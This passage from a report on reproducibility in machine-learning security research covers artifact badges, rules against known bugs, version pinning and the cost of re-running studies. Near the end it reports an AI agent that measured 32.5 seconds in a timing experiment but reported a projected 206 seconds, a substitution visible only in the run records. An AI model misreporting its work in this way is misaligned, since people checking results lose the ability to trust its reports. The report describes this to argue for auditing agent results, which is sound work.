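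Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, examined 97 artifacts from the PETS and ACSAC conferences. All had the highest badge, so independent reviewers had once used them to reproduce the papers' main claims. About 12% were now impossible to find or lacked important parts. Of the rest, 27% needed resources that are hard to obtain and 22% failed to run within an hour. Mirkovic and colleagues could reuse only 43 of the 97, or 44%. Some of the artifacts dated from 2020, and a badge from that year is apparently weak evidence that the code still runs.

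### Seven rules against known bugs

The table compares seven common rules with bugs researchers have found in machine-learning software. It assumes people follow each rule properly but do nothing else.

| Rule | What it would probably have exposed | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Code release | Sabre's misplaced wrapper and DeepSec's departures from standard adversarial training, if somebody read the code | Faults inside libraries, such as the gradients that DeepSpeed discarded |
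| Pinned versions | No bug directly, but readers could tell which papers used a version with a known fault, such as Keras's averaging error | Every unknown bug in the pinned version |
| Containers | Missing packages and files, but no silent bug | Every silent bug inside the container |
| Repeated seeds | DeepSec's FGSM, whose results varied although the attack makes no random choices | Faults that affect all runs alike, such as PGD returning its last image |
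| Second implementation | DeepSpeed's discarded gradients, DeepSec's FGSM and the whitespace fault in a jailbreak test | PGD returning its last image, because four popular libraries did the same |
| Budget reporting | An attack whose ten steps could not reach the edge of its budget, and a run of APGD that never computed a gradient | Sabre's wrapper, because the attack used its full budget on a misleading gradient |
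| Published corrections | No new bug, but they would warn readers about papers that copied LUFFY's low baseline | Any bug that nobody has found |

A second implementation would have caught the most faults on this list, but none of the conference rules above requires one. It would still have missed the last-image fault, which Pintor and colleagues found by checking the images within a single run.

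Reporting an attack's budget helps only if authors report what the program did as well as the settings they used. A paper could accurately report APGD's default of ten steps in Torchattacks even though the attack made no backward passes. A counter around the model would have revealed this.

Running an experiment with several seeds is more useful for judging small differences than for finding bugs. It can even make a wrong result look more reliable, because a bug that lowers every run's score by five points doesn't widen the error bars.

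### Why a pinned version keeps its bugs

Pinning library versions keeps later software changes, including bug fixes, from altering a result. In the evaluation of k-winners-take-all, the last-image fault raised robust accuracy from an estimated 44% to 67%. A team that re-runs the evaluation with the pinned library will get 67% again and may conclude that the result is solid. If it uses a repaired version instead, it will get something closer to 44% and may conclude that it has made a mistake.

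The VeriGauge case shows how this could happen by accident. Moulton and colleagues could run the toolkit only by rebuilding an environment from several years earlier, which included version 3.0.1 of the attack library CleverHans. If that version returns only the last image, as an early TensorFlow version did, anyone who runs its PGD in the rebuilt environment will reproduce the old fault, even if they follow the instructions carefully.

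Old package versions also preserve security flaws. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) scanned 1,388 artifacts from the four leading security conferences and found that 605 (44%) relied on packages with reported vulnerabilities. Many of these flaws may be harmless in a research program that only its authors run, but they matter more if somebody builds the code into a public service.

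Researchers should still pin versions, because without them nobody can tell whether a known bug affected a paper. Anyone re-running the experiment should do so twice, first with the pinned versions and then with current ones. If the first run matches the paper and the second doesn't, something that changed between the versions caused the difference. It could be a repaired bug, a new bug or a different default setting, and the release notes or a search through the intermediate versions may show which. If both runs match the paper, that is better evidence than the first alone, although an unfixed bug would still affect both.

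Old code sometimes can't run with new libraries, as with VeriGauge. A second team can instead rewrite the important part, usually the attack, and apply it to the original trained model. Only 17% of the artifacts in the 2023 survey included a trained model, so in most cases the team would have to train its own. It would then be harder to tell whether a different result came from the attack or from the model.

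### What stricter checks cost

The 2023 survey took about eight person-years, or roughly 19 hours for each of the 744 papers at 1,800 working hours a year, even though most had no code to run. Conferences rely largely on volunteers for this work, which helps explain why they check availability for every paper but check results only on request.

Requiring reproduction for acceptance would also keep many papers out. In 2022, authors submitted 114 artifacts to USENIX's committee, and 65 (57%) earned the "reproduced" badge. Some of the others may not have applied for it. But all these authors volunteered, and the rate would probably be lower if participation were mandatory.

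AI agents can reduce the labour of re-running studies. ReproBridge's full package cost $139.61 per paper in model fees, not counting GPU time or audits. Wang and colleagues calculate that lower fees in later attempts would repay this after 8 to 13 complete rounds, depending on the model, though the same calculation gives about 76 rounds for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the cheapest of the four models. Few papers will get that many attempts, so the higher success rate is a better argument for the expense.

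Results reported by agents also need checking. In one timing experiment, an agent measured 32.5 seconds but reported a projected 206 seconds. The measured time would have passed the numerical test anyway, and the substitution was visible only in the records of the run. Two people reviewed 818 results from the study and judged 39 invalid. The better of the two automated auditors had caught 31 of those.

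The compute needed for extra runs depends on what has to run again. LUFFY's SFT baseline needs 192 GPU-hours, so five seeds would take 960 GPU-hours for one row of a results table. Shorter runs use less compute but can miss a bug whose effect builds up slowly, like the one Jiang and colleagues tested in Megatron-LM.

Repeating an attack usually takes much less computation than repeating the training, as the Sabre case showed. If a committee can do only one run for a paper that proposes a defence, it would therefore often learn more by trying an independent attack on the paper's trained model than by repeating the paper's own attack. An independent attack could show that the published number is wrong, whereas repeating the original attack confirms it.
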